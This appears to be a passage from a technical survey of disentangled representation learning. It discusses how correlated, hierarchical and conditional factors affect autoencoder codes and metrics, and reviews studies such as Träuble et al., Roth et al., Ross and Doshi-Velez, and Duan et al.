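Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see what representations networks learn when factors are correlated. Of these, 2,880 were variational autoencoders trained without supervision, using the six methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared. In each data set, they correlated one pair of factors by favoring images whose values for the two factors lay close to a line. For example, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. They also varied how closely the values followed the line.

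Among the models trained on 3D Shapes with the strongest correlation, the one with the best disentanglement score had one latent that moved along the line of correlation, changing size and angle together, and another that moved across it. These directions correspond to the sum and difference axes in the height example.

One study also measured how entangled each pair of factors was. Decision trees trained to predict the factors from the latents gave a weight to each pairing of factor and latent. A pair's score is the highest threshold at which the two factors are still connected through shared latents after weights below the threshold are dropped. For size and angle, which were correlated, the average score was 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for the uncorrelated pairs. The score for size and angle fell to 0.26 and then 0.13 as their correlation was weakened, and to 0.08 when they were uncorrelated.

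The effect was much smaller on the other data sets. At the strongest correlation, the correlated pair scored 0.17 on dSprites and 0.20 on MPI3D, against medians of 0.13 and 0.16 for the other pairs. Only the difference on 3D Shapes is large enough to be called substantial, though Träuble and colleagues use the word for all the data sets.

The mixed latents still had a regular structure. One model could reconstruct images whose combination of size and angle had essentially zero probability in training, and the codes of these images extended the grid formed by the codes of familiar combinations. If the mixing is close to linear, a few labels should be enough to undo it. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two entangled latents to the two factors, using 100 labelled images, and replaced the latents with its predictions. This lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using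 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. The correction fails if the mixing involves more than two latents, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order.

The remaining 1,380 models trained on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, with no label identifying that factor. They separated the factors much better, often perfectly, even though the factors were still correlated across the pairs. For example, two people of the same height with slightly different foot lengths are enough to show that foot length can change when height doesn't.

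### Whether a code should include the correlation

One could argue that it is reasonable for a network to encode correlated factors together. In the height example, the sum axis alone accounts for 90% of the total variance, so a single latent for "size" is a fair summary of the data. A model that has learned the correlation can also generate realistic people, while one that treats the factors as independent will generate many who look odd.

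Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for separating factors even when they are correlated. First, correlations change. Age and sex both affect height and foot length, so if a model is trained on adults of one sex and then applied to children, the relation between height and foot length may be different. Second, people want to ask what would happen if one factor changed alone, and a good model should be able to represent the same person with longer feet. Third, for fairness, a decision that ought to ignore a protected attribute should not depend on latents that mix it with other factors.

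Separating the factors cannot fully provide the benefit claimed in the third reason. If height depends on sex, a latent that encodes only height still gives information about sex, and a decision based on it can still favour one group. The other two reasons are stronger, but they concern how the representation will be used, and the photographs themselves do not rule out the "size" latent.

A model could also produce realistic samples without a mixed code, by keeping one latent per factor and storing the correlation in its prior. It could then sample typical people from the prior and still change one latent at a time. This option is easy to miss because so many methods make their latents both separate and independent. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) describes the aim of changing one factor through one latent as sound when the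 observed covariates (the recorded properties of each data point) are independent, but as failing when they are correlated. The aim does fail if the latents must be independent, but the plain code for height and foot length shows that it need not fail in general.

### Independence once a factor is known

Labels alone do not remove the conflict. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that if two factors are dependent, independent latents cannot both contain all the information about their factors. They therefore replace independence with two conditions:

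I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0.

The latents for height and foot length must be independent among people of the same height, and also among people with the same foot length. Overall, the latents may depend on each other, but only because height and foot length do.

Funke and colleagues test this on two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, observed through noisy measurements x₁ and x₂. (They give the noise a variance of 0.01, but their results match 0.1.) Reading the factors as height and foot length, the best linear estimates of height are these:

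| Condition on the latents | Estimate of height | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditionally independent | x₁, up to scale | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With no condition, the estimate uses foot length to correct errors in the measured height. This helps slightly while the correlation lasts and hurts when it disappears. Forcing the latents to be independent is worse in both cases, because the estimate of height then falls as the feet get longer. The conditional version is one percentage point worse on familiar data, but its estimate doesn't depend on the correlation.

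For neural networks, Funke and colleagues enforced the conditions with a discriminator, much as FactorVAE does, but shuffled latents only among examples that share a factor value. They tested this on photographs of celebrities, selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. An ordinary classifier failed to recognise 49% of the men who were not smiling, and the conditional version failed on 25%.

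The method needs labels for the factors, and the shuffling works only for discrete factors. Its users must also know in advance which correlations to disregard. Less obviously, the method assumes that each label covers one kind of behaviour. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, point out that a single label can cover several kinds, which they call modes. For example, "walking" includes both strolling and brisk walking, and people differ in which they do.

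Suppose two users walk equally often, but 90% of one user's walks are brisk and 90% of the other's are strolls. Among examples labelled "walking", pace and user then share 0.53 bits of information. An activity latent that records pace cannot be independent of a latent that identifies the user, so the condition forces one of them to lose information. If the activity latent drops pace, the classifier loses information it needs to tell a brisk walk from a run.

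Hu and Chen condition on the mode instead of the label. Because the modes are unlabelled, their method alternates between clustering the codes and enforcing independence within each cluster. If one cluster contains both strolls and brisk walks, enforcing independence erases the difference between them and makes the next clustering worse. To counter this, they use learned weights that preserve the information in each mode and show where to split a cluster.

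One test involved telling even digits from odd ones in coloured pictures, with the individual digits as hidden modes. Training data linked the digits to colours, and the test data reversed the link. A plain classifier reached 79.2% accuracy, the label-based conditions 58.5%, and Hu and Chen's method 85.2%. Conditions meant to correct for visible correlations can thus greatly reduce accuracy when hidden ones are present. Across seven data sets, Hu and Chen's method beat the best competitor on each by an average of 7.8 percentage points. It still needs labels for the factors, and it relies on modes that form clusters, which a smoothly varying walking speed might not do.

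### Requiring only that every combination is possible

Roth and colleagues loosen independence in another way, without labels. They ignore how often combinations occur and look only at the *support* S of a distribution, the set of values with positive probability. A code has *factorised support* if

S(p(z₁, …, z_k)) = S(p(z₁)) × … × S(p(z_k)).

Factorised support is a weaker condition than independence. It requires only that the latents can take every combination of the values they can take separately. In photographs, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A cow on sand is rare but possible, so latents for animal and background satisfy the condition although they are far from independent.

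The condition cannot distinguish the two codes in the Gaussian version of the height example, because Gaussian factors have no limits and both the plain code and the sum and difference code fill the whole plane. Roth and colleagues assume that the factors have bounded ranges. If height and foot length each range from −1 to 1, and every combination is possible, the plain code fills a square, so its support factorises. The sum and difference code fills a diamond, as in the earlier example for independent component analysis, so its support does not factorise. Unlike a test for independence, this comparison gives the same result however strongly the data cluster along the diagonal.

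The training penalty for this condition is computed on a batch of codes, two latents at a time. For each pair of latents, the method forms every combination of the values that occur in the batch, finds the distance from each combination to the nearest actual code, and keeps the largest distance. The penalty is the sum of these distances over all pairs. Four people at the corners of the square have codes (±1, ±1), so every combination is present and the penalty is 0. The sum and difference code turns them into (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The combination (1.41, 1.41) is now missing, and its nearest code is 1.41 away. This is the largest distance, so the penalty is 1.41. Mapping every image to the same point would also give 0, so the method also needs a reconstruction term.

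Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models. The table gives median values of Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a β-VAE without the penalty and then with it:

| Factors in the training data | 3D Shapes | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70.7, 91.2 | 32.2, 49.9 | 25.6, 32.8 |
| One correlated pair | 71.6, 80.9 | 9.5, 19.7 | 20.5, 28.4 |
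| One factor correlated with all others | 38.0, 63.5 | 11.4, 15.8 | 11.8, 16.1 |

The penalty helped in every case, including the one with uncorrelated factors, but scores on dSprites and MPI3D remain low when the factors are correlated. A score averaged over the whole code can also hide a single entangled pair, as Träuble and colleagues warned. On 3D Shapes, for example, correlating one pair of factors left the β-VAE's overall score almost unchanged.

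Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, had reached the same condition, factorised support, through a causal argument. If no latent variable causes another, any dependence between them must come from common causes. As long as those causes leave every combination of latent values possible, a disentangled code has factorised support, even if the causes are unobserved.

Wang and Jordan also claimed a converse, that among bounded codes with the same information, factorised support determines the latents up to order and rescaling. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) refuted this with a counterexample in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*. It starts with codes spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1. Each point within 0.9 of the centre is rotated about the centre by 3.6(r − 0.9) radians, where r is its distance from the centre, and the other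 points stay in place. This mapping is continuous and reversible, and the codes still fill the square evenly. But the code (0, 0) stays in place while (0.5, 0) moves to about (0.07, −0.50), so this change in the first factor now appears almost entirely in the second latent. Wang and Jordan responded by adding an assumption about how alternative codes relate to each other, but Ghosh and colleagues found it unclear what that assumption means for the process that generates the data.

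Factorised support is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement under Wang and Jordan's conditions, and Roth and colleagues' method still depends on the built-in biases of autoencoders.

Under the condition, which factors count as disentangled can also depend on the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* gives the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle from a central point. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent and their support factorises. On a round field, a ball at the far right edge cannot also be near the top, so these coordinates fail both tests, while distance and angle pass both.

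### Training on recombined codes

A recent method uses factorised support as a recipe. If every combination of latent values is possible, a code assembled from parts of two images should decode to a plausible third. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, train an encoder on such mixtures:

1. They encode two images and build a mixed code, taking each latent from one image or the other.
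2. They decode the mixed code into a new image.
3. A separate diffusion model, which has learned what the training images look like, guides the encoder towards mixtures that look realistic.
4. They encode the new image again and require the result to match the mixed code more closely than it matches the codes of other images.

This gave a disentanglement score of 0.84 on the standard 3D Shapes images, with independent factors, compared with 0.72 for the best earlier method they tested. On MPI3D the scores were 0.46 and 0.34. Much of this performance depends on the rule for mixing. For scenes with several objects, Jung and colleagues use another rule, which lets any latent replace any other, because two objects can swap places but a colour and a size cannot. Applying this rule to the factors of 3D Shapes lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.13.

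Correlated data bring back the problem of Proposition 1 in the third step. Suppose the diffusion model measured realism exactly, as the log-probability of an image in the training data. Mixing the plain codes of two random people would often combine a tall person's height with a short person's feet. With a correlation of 0.8, such mixtures have an average log-probability 1.78 nats lower than real examples. Factorised support accepts any combination that is possible, but these mixtures score lower on realism because they are less common. Mixtures of the sum and difference code would have the same average log-probability as real examples, because independent latents recombine into exactly the original distribution. The search for realistic mixtures therefore favours the entangled code on its own, and separating the factors depends on the other terms and the design of the network.

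### Scoring codes when the factors depend on each other

Correlated factors also distort the metrics used to evaluate a learned representation. Suppose people are either short or tall and have either small or large feet, with each value equally common, and that height and foot size match (short with small, tall with large) for 90% of people. A latent that encodes only height then carries 1 bit of information about height, but also 0.53 bits about foot size. The correlation lowers its score on Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity metric from 1 to 0.72.

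Almudévar and Ortega designed minimality and sufficiency for this situation. For a latent z, a factor y and an image x, minimality is I(z; y)/I(z; x) and sufficiency is I(z; y)/I(y; x). The minimality score uses the highest-scoring factor for each latent, and the sufficiency score uses the highest-scoring latent for each factor. The height latent scores 1 on both, because all its information about feet comes from height.

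One experiment compared sufficiency and minimality scores with older ones on 36 encoders for each of three image sets, varying how strongly the factors in the test data depended on each other. The encoders did not change, so a good score's ranking of them should still predict their usefulness. Sufficiency kept a stable relation to the accuracy of a small classifier limited to one latent and 1,000 examples, while the relation weakened sharply for the other scores. Only minimality consistently tracked the interventional robustness score of Suter and colleagues.

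Calculating the scores requires labels for every factor. It also requires sorting continuous values into bins, which is impractical when a factor has many dimensions and prevents networks from being trained directly on the scores. A strong correlation can also hide a missing factor. Suppose height and foot length agree for 99% of people, and a code has two latents that both record height. Its minimality is a perfect 1. Its sufficiency is 0.96 because height predicts foot length so well, even though the code cannot represent a tall person with small feet. The same code's sufficiency is 0.5 when it is tested on people whose height and foot length are independent.

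## Hierarchical and conditional factors

Some factors exist only when another factor has a certain value. For example, a rectangle has a separate width and height but a circle does not, so a circle with a width of 5 and a height of 3 is impossible. This differs from correlation between factors, which makes some combinations rare but still possible, such as a tall person with small feet. The definitions so far describe the world by a fixed list of factors, so they need a convention for factors that are absent.

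### A circle or a rectangle

Suppose each picture shows either a circle with one of ten radii, or a rectangle with one of ten widths and one of ten heights. There are 10 + 100 = 110 possible pictures. A flat code with one latent for the type and one for each of the three sizes has 2 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 combinations. It has more combinations than there are pictures because it includes a width even when the picture shows a circle.

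An encoder could fill an absent latent with a special value, such as 0 if real sizes run from 1 to 10. That makes 2 × 11³ = 2,662 combinations, of which only 110 occur. It could instead fill the latent with a random size. Each circle then has 100 codes, each rectangle has 10, and all 2,000 combinations occur. If both types are equally likely, and so are the sizes within each type, the results are these:

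| Requirement | Absent sizes are 0 | Absent sizes are random |
|---|---|---|
| Independent latents | Fails (total correlation of 3 bits) | Holds |
| Factorised support | Fails | Holds |
| Product of groups | Holds for sizes, not for type | Fails |
| One code per picture | Holds | Fails |

The total correlation is 3 bits because the type can be inferred from whether any one of the three size latents is 0. Filling the absent sizes with random values avoids this. Variational autoencoders tend to do so, because returning the prior for a latent that the decoder ignores adds nothing to the loss. But the mean of the encoder's output is then the same for every absent size, so codes made from means still have the dependence.

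The symmetry definition works for sizes if absent ones are set to 0. Cyclically shifting the widths of all rectangles is reversible, leaves circles unchanged and commutes with shifts of height and radius. The definition does not work for changes of type, because a reversible change would have to pair each of the 10 circles with its own rectangle, which leaves 90 rectangles without a partner. Switching types would be reversible if every circle kept a hidden width and height. But 100 hidden states would then produce the same picture of a circle and turn into 100 different rectangles, so no rule acting on the picture's code could determine which rectangle should result.

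Modularity is less affected, at least when it is defined by which factors determine each latent. If "absent" counts as a value, the code with zeros is modular and explicit. So is a code whose type latent never changes, because the type can be inferred from the zeros. Zhang and Sugiyama exclude such cases by assumption and leave them to future work. But under Ridgeway and Mozer's formula, which is based on mutual information, the code with zeros scores only 0.64. Its type latent scores 0 because it carries one full bit about every factor.

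### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for conditional existence, but also for levels of detail, as in animal, dog and terrier, and for parts within objects. Conditional existence is mainly a problem for definitions that require all combinations of values: independence, factorised support and products of groups.

The rule of one factor per dimension is hard to apply when one factor is a more detailed version of another. Take four equally common breeds, two of dog (terrier and poodle) and two of cat (Siamese and Persian). A latent that encodes breed carries 2 bits about breed but also 1 bit about species, and changing a terrier's species necessarily changes its breed. We could instead use a latent that encodes which of the two breeds within its species an animal belongs to. This latent is independent of species, but the same value now means "terrier" for dogs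 and "Siamese" for cats. A similar problem occurs in language models, where a feature for a narrow concept can absorb some cases of a broader one.

Factors that belong to individual objects are a problem for these definitions because objects have no natural order. A red cube and a blue ball make the same picture whichever one we list first, so no latent can belong permanently to "object 1". The symmetry definition also has a problem if swapping the two objects counts as a transformation. Moving the first object and then swapping gives a different result from swapping and then moving the first object, so swaps and moves don't form the direct product that the definition requires.

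### A tree of latents

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, based their definition on factors that exist only under certain conditions. Their motivating example is diabetes, in which some differences between patients may exist only within one type or subtype. They arrange the latents in a tree of groups. Each group has any number of continuous latents and at most one categorical latent, whose value determines the next group. Only the latents along a data point's path are active. Ross and Doshi-Velez compare this to a settings menu in which choosing an option reveals more sliders. For the shapes, choosing "circle" reveals a radius and choosing "rectangle" reveals a width and a height, which gives exactly 110 settings.

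Ross and Doshi-Velez require every factor to correspond one-to-one to some latent wherever the factor exists. Different latents may represent the same factor in different parts of the data, as long as they are never active together. One latent may also represent several factors that never occur together. A code for circles and rectangles could therefore have one latent for the type of shape and two for size, with the first size latent representing a circle's radius or a rectangle's width. This code is not modular in the ordinary sense, because one latent depends on two factors. Ross and Doshi-Velez accept it because a user adjusting the latents with sliders would hardly notice the difference, except that a slider's label would change with the type of shape.

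They test the correspondence by training one model to predict the factor from the latent and another to predict the latent from the factor. The score is the geometric mean of the shares of variance that the two models explain. If a factor s is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, a latent equal to s² scores 0. The latent can be predicted perfectly from s, but the model that predicts s from s² explains none of the variance because it can't determine the sign of s. The conditional version uses only data points where both the factor and the latent are active.

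*Spaceshapes* and *Chopsticks* are two kinds of test data in which some factors exist only for some examples. *Spaceshapes* has pictures of a moon, star or ship at varying positions. Moons have a phase, stars have a sharpness and ships have an angle. Some ships also have a jet, which adds its length as a factor. *Chopsticks* consists of lines of 64 points that vary in slope, height or both. A line may break halfway, which adds new factors for its right half, and that half may break again.

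The first of their two algorithms, MIMOSA, looks for the tree without labels:

1. It compresses the data with an ordinary autoencoder.
2. Around each point, it finds the directions in which neighbouring points spread out.
3. It joins neighbouring points with similar directions into components.
4. It builds a tree from the way components with more dimensions enclose those with fewer.

If the sizes in the earlier example were continuous, the circles would form a curve and the rectangles a surface, so we could tell them apart by the number of directions. The second algorithm, COFHAE, trains an autoencoder that switches latents on and off according to this tree. It estimates total correlation much as FactorVAE does, but shuffles each latent only among the data points for which that latent is active. For the code with zeros, this reduces the penalty from 3 bits to 0.

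MIMOSA found the correct tree for eight of the nine data sets. On the hardest version of Chopsticks, it usually missed two or three of the eight deepest components. COFHAE had the highest average score on all nine data sets and was nearly perfect on six, even though two of the six flat methods were given the true structure of the discrete factors. Stronger disentangling penalties often made the flat methods worse. Another test used one version of Chopsticks and supplied the true tree. An ordinary total-correlation penalty did not help there, but the conditional one brought the score close to that of a fully supervised model.

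Spaceshapes is weaker evidence that a tree is needed. Ross and Doshi-Velez note that a flat code can separate every factor in the dataset except the jet's length. One β-TCVAE used a single latent for both the moon's phase and the star's sharpness. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.69 under the conditional version of the metric, compared with 0.89 for a COFHAE model. Noise is a more practical limitation because it can make a curve look like a surface and cause errors in MIMOSA.

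### Groups of latents

Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues had earlier tried a milder change in *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018). They kept every latent active but divided the latents into groups, and they split the total correlation into dependence between groups, weighted by β in training, and dependence within groups, weighted by γ.

This does not solve the problem of absent factors. If width and height form a group in the code with zeros, 2 of the 3 bits of total correlation lie between groups and 1 lies within that group. A low β would penalise the 2 bits between groups only lightly, but γ would still penalise width and height for both being 0 whenever the picture shows a circle. Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty does not do this because it ignores absent sizes.

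Grouping latents helps when the designer knows which ones belong together. For handwritten digits, Esmaeili and colleagues used one discrete latent for the digit and a group of ten continuous latents for its style. Changing the stroke thickness then left the digit the same, whereas in a β-VAE it could turn the digit into another one. On dSprites, however, their method scored 0.39 on Eastwood and Williams's measure, about the same as the β-VAE's 0.41.

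They also used the weights to permit dependence. They trained a model with two groups of 25 topics on a collection of newsgroup messages, setting β to 0.1 and γ to 4. The model found correlations between topics in different groups, such as religion and Middle Eastern politics, while topics within a group stayed uncorrelated. An ordinary variational autoencoder found no significant correlations.

### Slots for objects

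Networks for scenes with several objects often divide the code into *slots*, each meant to describe one object. Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, says that such a code should give each object its own slot, separate the object's properties within that slot, and use the same latent for the same property in every slot.

Suppose a scene has objects A and B, each with a colour and a position, and the code stores them like this:

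| | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | Colour of A | Colour of B |
| Slot 2 | Position of A | Position of B |

Every latent encodes one factor, so Eastwood and Williams's score is a perfect 1. But each slot mixes two objects, and the first latent encodes colour in one slot and position in the other. Dang-Nhu measures these faults by adding up the importance of latents before calculating the score. Adding over all latents in a slot and all properties of an object tests whether objects are separate, and adding over slots and objects instead tests whether properties are. Both scores are 0 here. Dang-Nhu proves that if both are perfect, Eastwood and Williams's score is too, but this example shows that the converse is false.

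The arbitrary order of slots is another obstacle, because a network may put the red cube in slot 1 for one picture and slot 3 for the next. Dang-Nhu's method trains a model to predict the factors from the slots in their current order, then tries every order for each picture, keeps the one with the smallest prediction error, and repeats both steps. The resulting order exactly matched one based on the objects' outlines for 62% of pictures, compared with 0.83% by chance.

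Before this, researchers had judged the separation of objects by how well a network divided up the pixels. Dang-Nhu compared that measure with a score for separating objects in the code, using pictures containing several dSprites shapes. With its usual penalty on the latents, the network GENESIS scored 90% for the code and 85% for the pixels. Without the penalty, the code score fell to 64% and the pixel score rose to 96%. A network can therefore outline objects accurately while spreading information about each one over several slots. Removing the penalty did not always lower the code score, which rose from 52% to 60% for one version of another network, MONet.

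The same method can test other levels of a hierarchy. GENESIS divides each slot into one part for the object's outline and another for its appearance. Only the outline part stored position and orientation, but both parts stored information about shape and colour, partly because an outline also reveals an object's shape.

### When data determine a hierarchy

These scores need labels for the true factors. Recent theory asks when unlabelled data, or pictures with captions, would be enough to recover the hierarchy itself. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, study concepts such as a dog's breed, which makes certain kinds of eyes and fur likely to occur together. They prove that images alone can determine the low-level concepts, up to order and relabelling, and the graph above them, apart from some redundant structures. Their main conditions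 are these:

- Every combination of concept values has a positive probability.
- No two concepts have exactly the same neighbours in the graph.
- The image determines the concepts, and continuous attributes such as lighting change it continuously.
- The parts of the image that one low-level concept affects are not a subset of those that another affects.
- Each higher concept has enough children that depend on it alone and enough other neighbours, and no three concepts are all directly linked.

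The first condition rules out the circle and rectangle, since a circle never has a width. It also rules out a strict classification of animals, in which a cat is never a terrier. The theorem therefore covers hierarchies of influence, in which a breed makes an eye shape more likely, but not hierarchies in which one value excludes another by definition. On simulated hierarchies, the method recovered the graph with accuracy scores of 0.93 to 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for an earlier method that could not represent higher-level concepts.

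*Learning by Analogy* (2025) points out that an earlier result for continuous latents with non-linear relations recovered only groups of latents, so "eyes" and "nose" might stay mixed. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) recovers single latents by reversing the usual direction of causation, so that parts determine wholes. For example, wheels and a frame in the right arrangement make a bicycle. This approach requires the image to preserve the information at every level, the distributions to be smooth, and a change in a whole to affect its parts in sufficiently different ways.

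They also require each part to belong to a set of wholes that share no other part. If a car consists of wheels and doors, and a bicycle of wheels and handlebars, wheels are the only part they share. Doors must also belong to another whole, such as a house. The learned model must not link any whole to more parts than the true model does. Captions then help identify the top level, and each level helps identify the one below. If knights and horses always appeared together, the model would learn them as a single concept.

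To test the idea, Kong and colleagues looked for features in an image generator that starts from noise and gradually removes it. Switching off the most active feature at an early, noisy stage changed the picture far more (a perceptual difference of 0.220) than doing so at a late stage (0.002). This fits a hierarchy from coarse to fine, but it doesn't show that the generator or its training pictures meet the theorem's conditions.

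*Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) extends the question to time series, in which each latent depends on earlier latents as well as on its parents in the hierarchy. It defines recovery for both blocks of latents and individual latents.

### The cost of flattening

One could argue that hierarchical definitions are unnecessary because a value for "absent" turns any hierarchy into a flat list. The flat list loses no information, since the code with zeros distinguishes all 110 shapes. Engineers often use such a value when they search for good designs and some choices depend on others. For example, the fuel of a rocket's third stage is a choice only if the rocket has a third stage. *A First Analysis of Kernels for Kriging-based Optimization in Hierarchical Search Spaces* (2018) lists filling in a constant as one of three treatments for such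 variables, alongside building the hierarchy into the model.

Bussemaker, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints*, measure the surplus that flattening creates by dividing the number of combinations the variables allow by the number of valid designs. If absent sizes take one of the ten existing values, the ratio for the shapes is 2,000/110, so only about one random code in 18 is valid. For a suborbital vehicle, the ratio is 22.8. The surplus also affects anyone who generates pictures by changing one latent at a time, because changing the type in a valid code usually makes the code invalid.

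The value used to code an absent factor also affects scores. Ross and Doshi-Velez call coding it as 0 an arbitrary choice. If a missing width is coded as 0, the type of shape alone explains 65% of the variance in width, but if it is coded as 5.5, the middle of the range, the type explains none. Bussemaker and colleagues use 0 for discrete variables and the middle of the range for continuous ones, so treating width as continuous rather than discrete would change the result.

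Flat codes can also be much longer than hierarchical ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez imagine data in which seven eighths of the points need one number and the rest need eight. With 32 bits per number, a flat code takes 256 bits per point, while a tree averages 61, including one bit to mark which kind of point it is. They suggest, but have not proved, that a search for the shortest description might therefore find the hierarchy without being told it. Flattening can't help find the hierarchy, because a designer must already know that width depends on the type of shape before adding a value for "no width".

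## Who decides what the true factors are

Except for statistical independence, every definition so far needs something that the observations do not supply: a list of factors, a decomposition of a symmetry group, or a set of possible interventions. Whether a code is disentangled may therefore depend on who wrote the list. The argument has four premises:

1. A code is disentangled only relative to a list of factors or transformations.
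2. Different lists can generate the same data.
3. The data alone do not determine which list is right.
4. Nothing else determines it either, so somebody has to choose.

The mixed shift-and-hue decomposition of the grid world is an example of premise 2, and Locatello and colleagues' impossibility proof supports premise 3. Most people who reply to the argument therefore deny premise 4. They look for something outside the data, such as the actions available to an agent, that makes one list of factors better than the others.

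### Colour under two lists

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, use colour as their example. A screen describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 1. People more often think in terms of hue, saturation and brightness. In one common version, brightness is the largest of the three amounts, and saturation is the gap between the largest and the smallest, divided by the largest. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0° and green at 120°. The two lists describe the same colours:

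| Change | Red, green, blue | Hue, saturation, brightness |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) | (0°, 0.5, 0.8) |
| Brightness halved | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0°, 0.5, 0.4) |
| Hue turned by 120° | (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) | (120°, 0.5, 0.8) |
| Green raised to 1 | (0.8, 1, 0.4) | (80°, 0.6, 1) |

If the true factors are listed as red, green and blue, a code with one latent for each is modular. The same code is mixed if the factors are listed as hue, saturation and brightness, since halving the brightness changes all three latents. A code with latents for hue, saturation and brightness has the opposite result, since raising green changes all three. Disentanglement scores are computed against a single "canonical" list, so, as Duan and colleagues point out, a model that has learned hue, saturation and brightness will score lower if that list is red, green and blue.

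*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) tests image networks on hue, saturation and brightness. In a network trained with a method called SimCLR, changes in brightness disturbed the estimate of saturation, but changes in saturation hardly affected the estimate of brightness. Someone interested in red, green and blue would have to run a different test.

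Statistics do not settle which list is right, because the factors on two different lists can both be independent. Suppose each picture is a plain patch of colour whose amounts of red, green and blue are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Hue, saturation and brightness are also independent. Brightness is the largest of the three amounts. Whatever its value, the other two are evenly spread between 0 and that value, so their ratios to it give no information about brightness. For any given saturation, the middle amount is evenly spread between the smallest and the largest, which makes every hue equally likely. Both codes therefore have zero total correlation and, if we leave out greys, which have no hue, factorised support. Someone who denies premise 1 and asks only for independent latents has to accept both.

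Another reply is to deny premise 2 for this case and treat colour as a single three-dimensional factor. Higgins and colleagues' symmetry definition allows this because it lets the colour subspace have any suitable axes. The two lists then describe the same factor. But this doesn't help a user who wants to change only the brightness, and it doesn't apply to lists that mix colour with position.

Duan and colleagues accept that disentanglement is relative to a choice of factors, so they count a model as disentangled if it inverts any plausible process that could have generated the data from independent factors. Their definition then depends heavily on what counts as plausible, because the strip's code of remainders also inverts a process with independent factors.

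### Lists built into the datasets

This problem rarely arises in experiments on synthetic images, because the makers of the dataset have already chosen a list of factors. Burgess and Kim gave their graphics program one colour setting for each surface instead of three. Matthey and colleagues described position by horizontal and vertical coordinates rather than by distance and angle from the centre.

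Drawing every combination of the chosen factors once makes those factors independent, but it can make rival factors dependent, such as distance and angle on a square field. *FactoShapes*, a dataset from *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026), shows the same effect for colour. In one version, hue varies while saturation and brightness stay at their maximum. One of the red, green and blue values is therefore always 1 and another is always 0, so most combinations of the three never occur. Independence and factorised support favour hue on these images, but only because the designers fixed saturation and brightness.

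Researchers can also build their own idea of colour into a representation through the format of the images. In *SCAN* (2017), which describes a system for learning visual concepts, a β-VAE had trouble separating the colours of objects, walls and floors in pictures from a 3D game world. It succeeded after the researchers converted the pixels from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness, which they considered closer to human intuition. The network then used one latent for the hue of each surface and another for its brightness. It still turned some red floors magenta, probably because a straight axis puts these neighbouring hues at opposite ends.

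Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, argue that standard benchmarks make the chosen factors easy to find. The encoder's noise sometimes leads the decoder to confuse two images. This adds less reconstruction error when their pixels are similar, so training places similar images close together in the code. In most benchmarks, images with nearby factor values also have similar pixels, so the layout of the code follows the factors. On dSprites, changing the horizontal position alters the pixels by 0.058 on average, compared with 0.017 for orientation. Ranking all the factors by this average change gives the order in which networks learn them.

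Michlo and colleagues built a dataset called XYSquares to remove the help that models get from overlap between similar images. Each image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each in one cell of an 8 × 8 grid. The cells do not overlap, so moving a square by one cell changes as many pixels as moving it by seven. People can easily see the six factors, which are the row and column of each square, but a β-VAE scored extremely poorly, and so did a network that learned from pairs of images that shared some factors. Scores improved greatly when the training objective also compared blurred versions of the images, in which nearby squares overlap more than distant ones. The researchers could choose this remedy because they already knew that position was a factor.

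### When a latent changes its meaning

Even when researchers agree on a list of factors, the meaning of a latent variable may remain open. In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) consider pairs of images that show the same type of car from two unknown viewpoints. The encoder has to represent the type in one part of its output and the viewpoint in another. The pairs are enough to recover the type, since its part must be the same for both images. But Szabó and colleagues prove that the pairs do not guarantee that the viewpoint can be recovered if at least two viewpoints are equally likely.

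In their example there are two types of car, and the viewpoint v is evenly spread between −180° and 180°. An encoder may output v for the first type and −v for the second. The viewpoint latent is still independent of the type, and the two together determine the image. A decoder that knows the type can undo the reversal, so every reconstruction is perfect. The fault appears when parts from different images are combined. If the first car is at 30°, giving its viewpoint latent to the second car produces a picture of the second car at −30°.

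Szabó and colleagues call this the *reference ambiguity*, because each type of car has its own frame of reference. The strip's code (p, h − p mod 4) has the same fault, since a second latent of 1 means hue 1 at position 0 but hue 2 at position 1.

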